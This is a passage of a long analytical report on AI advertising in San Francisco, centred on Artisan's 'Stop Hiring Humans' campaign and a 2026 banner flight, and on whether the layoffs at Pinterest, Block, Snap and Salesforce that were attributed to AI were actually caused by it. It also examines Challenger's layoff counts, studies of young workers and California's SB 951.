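The mildest example comes from Linear, which makes software that engineers and designers use to plan their work. Its ad borrows Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, with God's hand reaching toward a cluster of small cursor hands above the words "Agents. At your command." Linear's agents do a lot of the coding themselves, but the ad presents them as following human commands. Cristina Cordova, the chief operating officer, said the company wanted to avoid any suggestion that AI replaces people and to present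 humans as "the ones who have taste and judgment". She didn't mention Artisan in her comments, so the ad may be ordinary positioning rather than a reply.

By 2026, "human" had become a common reassuring word in AI advertising. Il Foglio compares its use to "plant-based" on airport food and "natural" on powerful stain removers.

### A parody that people believed

Replacement.AI instead exaggerated the threat. In late 2025, a two-sided billboard above a bar at 16th and Market advertised an AI that does your daughter's homework, reads her bedtime stories, "romances her" and "deepfakes her", all of it "totally legal". The campaign also ran in Times Square. Its website describes humans as "no longer necessary" and "Stupid. Smelly. Squishy.", and offers a chatbot for children called Humbert, presumably after the child abuser who narrates *Lolita*. It also suggests hobbies for life after work, such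 as "machine worship" and "violent crime".

There was no such product. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* explains that everything on the site leads to a form that helps visitors write to their elected representatives about unsafe AI development. Who paid for the billboards remains unclear. A man who gave his name as Chase Hardin told the television station KRON4 that "the punchline is obviously on humanity", according to Hoodline's *Castro Reels as 'Replacement.AI' Billboards Declare Humans 'No Longer Necessary'* (2025).

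Some people still took the ad seriously, including a Reddit user whose post started an argument about media literacy. Gazetteer SF blames the tone of real ads such as Artisan's. Companies had spent a year telling people in earnest that they were obsolete, so people could no longer assume that an insulting billboard was a joke.

The confusion further weakens Sang's claim that Artisan's slogan was obviously ironic, although the company's first billboards appeared before the public expected such advertisements.

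Gazetteer SF disliked this campaign's methods as much as Abby Connect's, and complained that even opponents of AI now advertised insincerely. The complaint is weaker here because Replacement.AI, though it used outrage to get attention, asked people to contact a politician and wasn't selling receptionist software. Broke-Ass Stuart praises it for giving angry people something concrete to do, though no figures show how many contacted a politician.

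### Who was buying the billboards

KQED surveyed the city's AI advertising in March 2026 and found Artisan's ads "mostly gone". Artisan didn't respond to KQED's interview request. Two likely reasons the ads disappeared are that Sang planned to move on from the slogan and that the advertising contracts ended.

KQED adds that the fear and anxiety the ads provoked "have taken hold", citing a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than 70% of American adults feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A few dozen billboards can't have moved a national poll much, and news of layoffs at local companies was a more obvious cause of worry. But the ads did affect how some residents felt about their streets. Angélica Castro, a community health worker, told KQED that AI billboards "make you feel like you're some sort of problem for being a human".

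Other companies' spending more than made up for Artisan's absence. Billboard rental revenue in San Francisco rose by around 30% between 2023 and 2025, according to figures the advertising company Outfront Media gave NPR in a story republished by Michigan Public. The city has banned new billboards since a vote in March 2002, and Il Foglio reports that all 1,500 spaces are taken. With supply fixed, most of the extra revenue probably came from higher prices. The best sites now cost up to $3 million a year, and advertisers wait months for one. *Tech ads on the New York subway are up 50% this year* (Capelouto, 2026) reports, using Outfront's data, that technology companies accounted for about 40% of advertising across all media in San Francisco in the first quarter of 2026.

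New York was behind but catching up. Technology companies' share of the ads on subways and buses rose by half in a year, to 15% in the first quarter of 2026. The implied share a year earlier, 10%, is consistent with OUTFRONT (2026), which reports that technology made up about 10% of its New York sales after growing more than 30% between 2024 and 2025. All these numbers come from a company that sells the space and benefits when advertisers think their competitors are buying it. They also cover technology as a whole, so AI advertising alone could have grown faster or slower.

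Victoria Mottesheard, a marketing executive at Outfront, told Capelouto that one reason for the growth was that AI companies find it harder to reach customers through the online channels they used to rely on, as people let chatbots and agents do their searching. She said this puts "a bigger premium on reaching real humans". The AI company Friend said it spent more than $1 million on ads in New York's subway stations in 2025, over twenty times what Artisan said it had spent in Manhattan.

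## The banner flight of 29 April 2026

Artisan's advertisements had mostly disappeared from San Francisco's streets by March 2026. At the end of April, a plane towed a banner with the company's "Stop Hiring Humans" slogan over the city. The evidence for the flight is a handful of posts on X and one IBTimes UK article that reproduces them.

Polymarket, a betting site whose X account also posts breaking news, announced on 29 April that a plane with a "Stop Hiring Humans" banner was flying over San Francisco. Marc Lou, a software developer, posted an image with the words "Only in San Francisco". Two other accounts, PiQ and Neet News, attached images the same day. IBTimes UK doesn't say who took them, or whether they are separate pictures or copies of one. The flight still almost certainly happened, because several accounts posted about the plane within a day and nobody seems to have called it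 a fake.

### Was it Artisan's plane?

The evidence that Artisan paid for the flight is weaker. Neet News wrote that the company had "expanded" its billboard campaign and was "now flying banners above the city". IBTimes UK also names Artisan, but it cites no source for this and quotes nobody from the company about the flight, so it may have followed the Neet News post. Artisan and its staff do not appear to have commented on the flight. No San Francisco newsroom appears to have covered it, although several had reported on the billboards.

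Carmichael-Jack dated an essay about the billboards 3 May, four days after the flight. In the current version, revised in August, he discusses the ads in San Francisco and New York but does not mention a plane. In mid-May, IBTimes UK reported his account of where the campaign had spread since its launch, which included Times Square and Manhattan bus stops but no plane.

This silence is odd for a company that had boasted of amplifying the campaign whenever it got attention, though perhaps the flight got too little. Artisan is still by far the most likely advertiser, because the slogan was its own, it was four weeks from launching a new version of Ava, and it doesn't seem to have denied responsibility. Someone else could have hired the plane, since by then Abby Connect had put up unsigned posters and Replacement.AI had advertised a product that didn't exist.

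If the plane was Artisan's, the company had gone back to its bluntest wording. The posts and the article quote only the three words, without the asterisk that Artisan added to some billboards in 2025, when it was talking about replacing the slogan. Space may have been a factor, since "Stop Hiring Humans" has 16 letters and adding "For Work They Hate" would have nearly doubled the length.

### Tuesday or Wednesday

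IBTimes UK dates the flight to 29 April in its first sentence and to "Tuesday" near the end, but 29 April 2026 was a Wednesday. The weekday is probably wrong.

Time zones are another possible explanation. San Francisco is eight hours behind London, so a post written there after 4 p.m. on Tuesday 28 April would be dated Wednesday for a reader in Britain. The sun sets shortly before 8 p.m. in San Francisco at that time of year, so a plane could have flown late on Tuesday afternoon and a British newsroom could have seen posts about it dated 29 April. Wednesday is still the better guess, because it requires only one careless word, but the original posting times in Californian time would show which day is correct.

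Nobody has published the name of the pilot or operator, the time of day, the length of the flight or the price. The only description of the route is that the plane "circled". Whether it flew more than once is unclear. Neet News wrote "banners", in the plural, but this is weak evidence for a second flight because all known witness posts date from a single day.

### How a plane tows a banner

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Information for Banner Towing Operations* (2018) describes how a pilot usually picks up a banner in flight. A ground crew lays out the banner and hangs a loop of its towline between two poles. The pilot takes off with a hook stowed on a line, lowers the hook at a safe height, and approaches the poles at about 250 feet. The plane dips, the hook catches the loop, and the pilot climbs steeply at full power so that the banner peels off the ground instead of coming up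 with a jerk.

A rigid pole at the front of the banner keeps it from rolling in the air. The towing gear includes a deliberately weak link, which breaks before an overload can endanger the plane. At the end of the flight, the pilot returns to a drop zone and releases the banner from about 300 feet before landing.

The pickup is the most dangerous part. A pilot who pulls up too sharply can stall close to the ground, and a hook that strikes a hard surface can bounce forward over the plane and tangle in the tail. A banner that comes loose later may not damage the plane but can hurt people below.

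Because of these risks, the FAA's rule 14 CFR 91.311 bars pilots from towing anything behind a civil aircraft without a certificate of waiver. A separate rule covers gliders and unpowered ultralights. An operator must apply for the waiver at least 45 days ahead and list its pilots and aircraft. It must also demonstrate its largest banner to the FAA, and may not tow anything bigger.

A waiver can last two years and cover all 48 contiguous states. An operator that already has one needs to give only seven days' written notice before working in another FAA district. Artisan could therefore have booked the plane months before the flight or only about a week before.

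The waiver also requires the operator to record the date of each tow and the aircraft's registration number, keep the record for at least 12 months, and show it to the FAA on request. For this flight, that period runs until the end of April 2027. The record would confirm the date and show whether the same operator towed banners on other days. The FAA accepts invoices as the record if they contain those two details, and an invoice would presumably also include the customer's name and the price. But operators don't have to show these records to journalists.

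### The limits over San Francisco

Banner planes may fly only between sunrise and sunset, and only in weather clear enough for the pilot to navigate by sight. Around crowded areas, they must stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest nearby obstacle. Salesforce Tower, the tallest building in San Francisco, is 1,070 feet high, so a plane passing close to it would have to fly more than 2,000 feet above the street. It could fly much lower over low-rise residential districts. Pilots should never fly a banner directly over an open-air crowd at any height.

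San Francisco International Airport lies just south of the city, inside Class B airspace, the tightly controlled zone around the busiest airports. The FAA redrew this zone in August 2018 to keep airliners on instrument approaches inside it and reduce the risk of collisions. A banner pilot must be in two-way radio contact with air traffic control before flying there and must follow its instructions. The floor of the airspace rises in steps away from the airport, so whether this plane entered it depends on its route and height.

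City law has had less effect. In July 2013 an amendment to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Code* (2013) banned aerial advertising over the course of the America's Cup, a sailing competition hosted by the city. The city had promised the organisers protection from "ambush marketing", in which companies exploit an event without paying to sponsor it. But the ban exempted anyone with an FAA waiver for the flight, which every lawful banner plane needs. The ban passed by six to five and expired on 30 September that year.

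The supervisors also considered a permanent citywide ban on aerial ads. Namowitz reports in *Doubts cast on San Francisco aerial ad ban* that the pilots' association AOPA wrote to the city in November 2013 asking it to drop the idea, because only the FAA may regulate airspace. The *San Francisco Examiner* had already described the proposal as stalled because the city's authority was unclear.

AOPA's legal argument was weaker than it sounded. AINonline's *California banner-tow ban nixed; Hawaii’s ban could be next* (2008) recounts that a federal appeals court whose rulings also bind California had upheld Honolulu's ban on aerial advertising. The court relied partly on a passage in an FAA handbook that made operators responsible for knowing about local restrictions. The FAA later deleted the passage, and Huntington Beach then dropped its own ban. But the FAA's 2018 sample waiver again states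 that it does not override state law or local ordinances, and it leaves the operator to resolve any conflict. That wording would help a city defend a new ban, though a court might not find it enough.

Advertisers who hire a plane also avoid the wait for one of San Francisco's scarce billboards. In *San Francisco Aerial Advertising*, Van Wagner Aerial offers any business banner flights over the city and suggests flying them during festivals and sports matches. The company describes flying "right above" festival crowds, which seems to conflict with the FAA's advice.

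Van Wagner Aerial lists no price, but as a rough guess, an ordinary banner flight costs between several hundred and a few thousand dollars, depending on its length and the distance from the airfield. Even at the top of that range, this flight would have cost a small fraction of the nearly $50,000 Artisan had spent on its Manhattan ads. Pictures of the banner on X could also reach far more people than saw the plane, as pictures of the billboards had.

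### Jokes and a shrug

The reactions that IBTimes UK collected were mild. PiQ jokingly asked whether "the smart play" would have been to have a drone tow the banner. Although the banner told employers to stop hiring humans, flying it required hiring at least one, a pilot with a commercial licence and a medical certificate. It probably required several, because the FAA also recommends a trained ground crew for the pickup.

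The next day, a user named Kevin Qi complained that Artisan had been doing "the same schtick for years now" and said he remembered it from 2024. His complaint points to a weakness in the strategy. Although the plane was new, the slogan had been around for about 18 months and was unlikely to shock many San Franciscans into sharing it.

Unlike some responses to the earlier campaigns, none of these posts threatened Artisan or called for vandalism. But five posts chosen by one news outlet are a poor sample of public reaction in the city, and angrier posts may exist. The article also gives no figures for likes, replies or views.

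The headline nonetheless claims that San Francisco is "no longer laughing". Most of the evidence for this predates the flight. The article cites a 2025 national poll and recent job cuts that employers had linked to AI, and it quotes local people from KQED's earlier reporting. One of them, a classroom assistant named Ian Molloy, spoke to KQED on a picket line during a four-day teachers' strike in February, two months before the flight. He said that the city's AI billboards gave him "existential dread", and that he did not want people who lose their jobs to AI to go hungry or become homeless.

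The article also quotes data scientist John Aziz, who called the campaign "maybe the worst corporate messaging I've ever seen". He meant the billboards with asterisks, so Artisan's softer wording had annoyed people too.

### The same month

Six days before the flight, TechCrunch's podcast Build Mode released an interview with Carmichael-Jack titled *Don't stop hiring humans. Stop hiring the wrong humans* (2026). The host, Isabelle Johannessen, spoke with him about building an AI startup, and the episode's description presents Artisan as "still betting on hiring exceptional human talent". A day later, the AI tools directory PoweredByAI posted the description under the title *Why Artisan still ‘loves hiring humans’ despite ‘Stop Hiring Humans’ billboards* (2026).

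Artisan had been sending both messages since 2024, but usually not this close together. Founders who listened to the podcast heard a chief executive who prized good employees, while people under the plane saw only the slogan. The podcast's title isn't much gentler than the slogan. It insults only the "wrong" workers instead of workers in general, which suits founders who worry about bad hires.

On Friday 10 April, 19 days before the flight, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the 20-year-old suspect also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. About five months earlier, OpenAI had told staff there to shelter in place after callers reported that a different man had threatened to kill people at its offices.

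The suspect in the April attack had posted 34 messages over two years on a public chat server run by Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Pause AI said that none explicitly called for violence. He had also joined an online forum run by Stop AI, a separate protest group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting there. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

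Researchers Goldman interviewed disagreed about the wider causes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, blamed rhetoric about human extinction for radicalising anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping peaceful campaigners with violent ones. He compared today's critics to the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, he said, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines disrupting their lives.

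Neither of them mentioned Artisan, and no evidence connects the attack with its advertising or with the flight 19 days later. But Artisan's staff had received death threats over the same slogan in 2024. It is unknown whether anyone at the company thought about the attack before the plane took off, and the flight could have been booked before 10 April.

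## The layoffs attributed to AI and what caused them

IBTimes UK linked the banner flight to job cuts at the technology companies Pinterest, Block, Snap and Salesforce, and wrote that AI-driven cuts were "no longer hypothetical". But the companies made different claims about AI. Block's chief executive said that AI tools let a smaller team do more. Pinterest said it was moving resources to AI. That is a weaker claim, because a company can lay off recruiters to pay for engineers without having automated recruiting.

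### Pinterest: moving money to AI

Pinterest, which has its head office in SoMa, the San Francisco district where one of Artisan's early ads told employers to interview Ava, announced its job cuts in late January 2026. Pinterest's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to US securities regulators, puts them at "less than 15%" of the workforce. Singh (2026), in *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI*, calculated a maximum of about 780 jobs from the company's 5,205 full-time employees. IBTimes UK's figure of roughly 700 is below that maximum but doesn't appear in the filing.

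Pinterest said the plan was meant to shift resources to "AI-focused roles and teams", prioritize AI-powered products, and speed up changes in how it sells. It didn't claim that software had taken over the work of the people who were leaving. It also planned to reinvest, so it may have replaced some of the lost jobs with different ones.

Singh adds that Pinterest was competing with TikTok and Meta for advertising budgets. Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment firm AJ Bell, told him that many companies have to show investors they are making cuts elsewhere to fund their spending on AI. If Pinterest was one of them, AI did lead to layoffs, but because spending on it left less money for salaries. Speaking generally rather than about Pinterest, two executives at that month's World Economic Forum meeting told Reuters that companies already planning layoffs would use AI as an excuse, which critics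 call "AI-washing".

### Block: fewer people, better tools

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, made a much stronger claim. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, published on 26 February 2026, he said the company was cutting its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools "can do more and do it better", and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

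Dorsey's argument doesn't include a list of the jobs AI had taken over or a comparison of teams' output before and after they had the tools. He later described on a podcast, quoted in Fortune (2026), how Block arrived at the number. He and his colleagues asked for the minimum number of people needed to keep the service running, then the minimum to satisfy regulators, then the minimum to meet promises to investors and rebuild the company around AI. They assumed the use of the latest AI tools and settled on a cut of about 40%. A company could ask the first two questions without any AI, and most would probably find they employed more than the minimum.

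Block wasn't in financial trouble. Gross profit in the last quarter of 2025 was 24% higher than a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast for 2026. But its share price had dropped by 40% since early 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People* (Small, 2026). The shares jumped more than 20% in early trading after the announcement, Kurtenbach (2026) reported.

The main rival explanation is that Block had hired too many people. Small reports that its staff grew from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022. The Decoder reports that the company capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023 and spent 2024 merging duplicated teams. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) also describes a restructuring that began in 2024. According to Fortune (2026), Dorsey admitted the over-hiring and blamed it partly on having built separate organisations for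 Block's two main products, Square and Cash App, but said the company had corrected that in 2024.

Even after the layoffs, Block employed about one and a half times as many people as in 2019. The company had also grown a great deal, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 4,000 people laid off were surplus before the AI tools arrived. Overstaffing and the AI tools probably both contributed to the layoffs. Block is a poor test of what the tools can do, because an overstaffed company can cut many jobs without much harm whether or not its AI tools work.

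Dorsey's forecast about other companies is easier to check. Nine months into the year it covered, announced layoffs across the United States were running well below the 2025 level, and hiring plans were up.

### Snap: the number an investor had asked for

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, announced its cuts two weeks before the flight. In *Organizational Changes at Snap*, Spiegel (2026) told staff that the cuts would affect about 1,000 "team members", including 16% of full-time employees, and that Snap would close more than 300 open roles. Snap had about 5,261 full-time employees in December, and 16% of that is roughly 840, so the other 160 or so were presumably contractors or part-time staff, though IBTimes UK treats the 1,000 and the 16% as the same people.

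Snap said that AI was helping it run with smaller teams and was generating more than 65% of its new code, according to Khaleej Times' *Snap to cut 1,000 jobs after activist pressure, bets on AI efficiency*. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much engineering time the company saved, because engineers also decide what to build and check what the software wrote. It is even less relevant to any jobs Snap cut outside engineering.

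Snap was also under pressure from Irenic Capital Management, an activist investor with an economic interest of about 2.5% in the company. In March, Irenic published a letter accusing Snap of over-hiring. Entrepreneur's *Snap Is Cutting 1,000 Jobs After an Activist Investor Said It ‘Over-Hired’* reports that the letter held up Meta and Block as companies that had become leaner through layoffs. The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) adds that Irenic had recommended eliminating about 1,000 roles.

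Irenic's number matches Snap's, which is strong evidence that the investor influenced the size of the cut. AI may have made management more willing to agree. Snap expected to save more than $500 million a year, and its shares rose 8% or 9% on the news, though they were still down about 31% for the year.

### Salesforce: a cut from 2025

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the San Francisco business software company Salesforce, said in a podcast interview around the start of September 2025 that its customer support staff had gone from about 9,000 to about 5,000 as AI agents took over customer queries. IBTimes UK wrongly lists those 4,000 jobs as evidence that the pace of cuts "accelerated" in 2026.

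Salesforce said afterwards that it had moved hundreds of support workers into other departments, including sales, and no longer needed to fill every support job that became vacant. The loss of 4,000 jobs therefore involved fewer than 4,000 dismissals.

Of the four employers, Salesforce tied AI most directly to a particular kind of work. Customer queries are repetitive, and a company can count how many its software resolves without a person. However, Salesforce sells the AI agents it was praising, so its statement about staffing was also an advertisement, like Artisan's billboards. IBTimes UK repeats the company's claim that AI handles half its workload but doesn't explain how anyone measured it.

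### How Challenger counts

The national figures in coverage of the flight came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the layoffs US employers announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. An AI-attributed layoff is therefore one for which the employer named AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. Challenger has tracked AI separately since 2023.

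CME Group (2026) summarizes the figures for traders. It says they are based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments and advises caution, partly because the count doesn't separate layoffs due soon from those planned for later.

IBTimes UK's figure of nearly 55,000 AI-attributed job cuts in 2025 is correct. The article compares it with the much lower count from two years earlier, but not with total announced cuts. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported 54,694 through November, less than 5% of the 1,170,821 cuts announced for all reasons. The overall 2026 totals below come mainly from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI counts for May 2026 come from CME Group, and those for later periods come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's release.

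| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | about 1,300 at most | 43,994 | about 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

AI-attributed cuts rose by 160% from one year to the next, while all cuts fell by 41%. Much of the overall fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% after the mass federal layoffs of early 2025. Excluding government, the total still fell by roughly 23%. In California, Artisan's home state, it fell by 21%. IBTimes UK was right that employers were blaming AI more often, but layoffs overall were falling.

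In March, the latest month with figures at the time of the flight, AI was the most common reason for job cuts, with 15,341 cuts, or 25% of the total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). A reporter writing in late April had good grounds for calling the trend real. The peak came in May, after the flight.

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose from about 3% in October to 28% in November. A few big announcements probably explain the jump, since the technology can't have changed that much in a month. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had more cuts than any other state. The insurer Allstate was also planning to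 shrink its staff as part of an AI efficiency program, and insurers announced a record 5,711 cuts.

The industry and state figures suggest that these two companies may account for most of the month's AI total. If so, many of the jobs counted in November 2026 will still exist in 2028. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) emphasises the spread beyond technology, as does Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes him as saying, "What is different is who is citing it."

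### Why a stated reason isn't proof

An employer knows more than outsiders about why it is cutting jobs, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it also has reasons to choose a flattering one. Saying that it hired too many people would be admitting poor management, while saying that AI has made it more efficient implies higher profits. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes the suspicion that companies are presenting "old-fashioned cost-cutting" as a result of AI. The rise in Block's and Snap's shares could have encouraged other companies to credit AI for their layoffs, although investors may simply have liked the savings. Pinterest's shares, however, fell 3.5% in early trading after its announcement.

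The count can also be too low. Fortune notes that some companies have played down any link between their layoffs and AI, perhaps because they feared the kind of anger Artisan was inviting. Challenger's tally of layoffs also doesn't include jobs that a company quietly leaves unfilled.

Showing that AI caused a layoff requires evidence that the software now does the work and that the employer would otherwise have kept the worker. None of the four companies published evidence of both. Challenger and the labor-market data firm Lightcast say that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), whose headline figure seems to be an earlier running total. Salesforce named that work in broad terms, but Dorsey did not name it in his letter.

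Even if AI caused all 142,393 cuts, they would equal about 0.09% of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls. The wider job market was weak but far from collapse. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs in November, but that unemployment fell to 4%.

### What people feared, and what happened to young workers

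The public feared much larger job losses than these numbers show. In the 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that KQED cited, 71% of 4,446 US adults feared that AI would put too many people permanently out of work. The sample is large enough that random error is only a point or two. The poll predates the cuts at Pinterest, Block and Snap, so they can't have caused that fear. IBTimes UK overstates the result when it refers to the 71% "who already fear what AI means for their careers". The question was about people in general, so someone with a secure job, or no job, could easily have answered yes.

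Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with occupations where it can do few. If AI is reducing employment, employment should be weaker in the first group. Three studies from 2026 made this kind of comparison and reached different conclusions.

In August, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs, and part of it could come from growth in the comparison group. It is still large, and it affects the age group that companies hire for many entry-level office jobs.

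The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. This suggests employers were hiring fewer beginners while keeping existing staff. It also fits the American result, because a company that stops recruiting graduates will soon have fewer 23-year-olds even if it dismisses nobody.

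Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a cause that affected young people across the economy, perhaps high interest rates or weak demand. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller effect from AI on top of the general decline.

Timing also complicates all such comparisons. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when interest rates were rising quickly and technology companies were beginning to reverse their pandemic hiring. Software and other office jobs were exposed to all three at once. Comparing workers within the same firm or industry can remove some of the overlap, but it can't easily remove all of it.

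The studies give stronger evidence that AI is reducing the hiring of young people in some occupations than that it is causing mass layoffs. The evidence on hiring is still mixed, with Canada the main exception. Several studies mentioned in CFi.CN's report likewise found no large-scale unemployment from AI but a greater effect on people early in their careers. Artisan's slogan was also about hiring, although the coverage that followed the flight was mostly about firing.

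### BDRs and other sales jobs

There is little evidence about layoffs among business development representatives (BDRs), the job Artisan targets. Challenger's published figures break down layoffs by industry, state and reason, but not by occupation, so they don't show how many BDRs lost their jobs. The findings on young workers may apply to BDRs, since the job is junior and involves a lot of writing and research. But an average across many occupations exposed to AI can hide large differences between them, and BDRs also spend much of the day on the phone.

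The company documents contain only hints about how the layoffs affected salespeople. Pinterest listed "accelerating the transformation of its sales and go-to-market approach" among the aims of its restructuring, but did not explain whether that meant fewer salespeople, different ones or more software. Before its layoffs, Block was expanding its field sales teams, who visit businesses in person, according to its shareholder letter, which also reported that new payment volume from sales-led efforts grew by 62% in the fourth quarter, against a target of 40%. Dorsey did not say how many of these salespeople kept their jobs.

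A BDR team might shrink without any layoffs, so layoff counts would miss it. In Bertuzzi's survey, promotions and resignations alone removed about 27% of reps in a year at the median company. At that rate, a firm with ten BDRs that stopped replacing those who left would have about seven after one year and five after two. SaaStr likewise did not replace its two departing SDRs.

The same turnover makes it hard to test Carmichael-Jack's claim that customers' sales teams grow after they adopt Ava. Growing companies are more likely to buy sales software, and a team can add account executives while its BDR jobs disappear. A fair test would track BDR numbers at Artisan's customers and at similar firms that didn't buy Ava. Neither Artisan nor anyone else seems to have published such a test.

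### California's notice law

In February 2026, the month of Block's announcement, California legislators introduced SB 951, a bill by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes that would have made employers give early warning of layoffs caused by automation. California's existing law, Cal/WARN, required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. But it did not require employers to identify when AI was the reason, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

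The early version of SB 951 would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before automation displaced 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. Employers with more than 100 workers would have had to give those affected the first chance to bid for other jobs in the company, and could not have dismissed them during the notice period without good cause. An employer that gave no notice would have owed each worker up to 60 days of back pay. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm that advises employers, also warned that workers and local governments could have sued.

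The bill would also have required employers to notify the state if they permanently stopped recruiting for a job because of AI, even if they dismissed nobody. The bill's term for this was "technological cessation in hiring", which is close to what Artisan's billboards recommended.

Legislators removed most of this in stages, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). They first cut the notice period to 60 days, then dropped the separate system of notices and worker protections and added disclosure rules to Cal/WARN instead. They kept the duty to report a halt in hiring in that version but removed it in the next. On 31 August, the Assembly passed the final version by 56 votes to 15 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 10. The governor signed it on 30 September.

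The law therefore keeps the existing 60 days' notice, as the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) shows, although the summary above that text still describes a 90-day version. Employers must give notice when they lay off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that has employed 75 or more, or when they relocate or close such a site. If AI or other automation replaced jobs and caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must label the notice as a technology displacement. It must also give the number, occupation and location of those layoffs, the tasks it will automate and the type of system involved. The state will publish summaries of the notices and a quarterly total. The law has no special start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

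These notices could be more informative than Challenger's count because they will tie each claim about AI to particular jobs and tasks. If the law had been in force in February and Block had dismissed enough people at a large Californian site, the company would have found it difficult to leave Dorsey's explanation to shareholders out of its notice. Pinterest could more easily have argued that the rule didn't apply, since it described moving money to AI rather than replacing workers with it. Employers still judge first what counts as a "substantial" cause, and those that want to avoid bad publicity have a reason to decide that AI was a minor factor.

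Most decisions to buy software like Ava will fall outside the law, because few companies dismiss 50 business development representatives at one site within a month, and a company that stops replacing them has nothing to report. Instead of requiring the hiring notices, legislators asked the state's Employment Development Department to report by 1 January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The report may include recommendations for a public notice when an employer stops hiring people for a job because of AI.

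## How Artisan explained, then retired, the slogan, May to December 2026

Artisan explained its slogan within days of the banner flight. Carmichael-Jack's essay about the billboards is dated 3 May 2026, although IBTimes UK gives 2 May. He wrote that "Stop hiring humans" was about "a category of work", meaning the worst part of outbound sales: sending bulk email, reworking templates and building lists.

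He revised the essay in August, but most of the argument was already in the May version. *The Sequence*, a hostile Substack essay from that month, mentions his points about cold calling, a phone dialer for human reps, universal income and shorter working weeks.

His new explanation is hard to reconcile with what he had told TechCrunch a year before, that the billboards were "mostly just for attention". Both could be true, but one of Artisan's softer billboards had already matched the essay by adding "To Write Cold Emails" after an asterisk. If the plane over San Francisco was Artisan's, the company had gone back to the slogan without that qualifier a few days before explaining that it meant something narrower.

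### The misery of cold email

Carmichael-Jack argues first that the work harms the people who do it. He describes a BDR typing "a slightly tweaked version of the same opening line" eight hundred times a week, to strangers who mostly ignore it.

Eight hundred emails a week is too many for a typical rep. Bertuzzi's median rep sends about 300 emails and LinkedIn messages in a five-day week, and adding every phone call and text brings the total to only 560. Some reps surely send 800 emails a week, but they would be using software that sends a prepared sequence to a list, not typing each email.

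Few people would defend the tedium, but his argument that it causes harm is weaker because it relies on claims about short tenure and burnout that Bertuzzi's survey doesn't support.

The essay also blames constant rejection and a quota that rises every quarter, and Ava removes neither. A manager whose reps produce more meetings might well raise the quota again. Carmichael-Jack counts rejection among the miseries of email but lists "handling rejection" among the valuable skills reps learn on the phone. A rep who leaves the email to Ava and spends the day calling will hear "no" more often, and from a live person. That may still be a better job, because calls sometimes lead to a real conversation, but he offers no evidence that phone-only reps are happier or stay longer.

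### Cold calling as the way into sales

Many account executives start as BDRs, so software that does a BDR's work could cut off the supply of experienced sellers. Carmichael-Jack answers that email never taught anyone to sell, and that people learn by calling strangers, reading their reactions and persuading them to keep listening. Human reps still make those calls, and Artisan built its dialer for them.

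He is probably right that talking to buyers teaches more than editing templates. But he treats everything except the calls as drudgery, and some of it isn't. An account executive preparing for a big deal also has to research the company and work out whom to contact.

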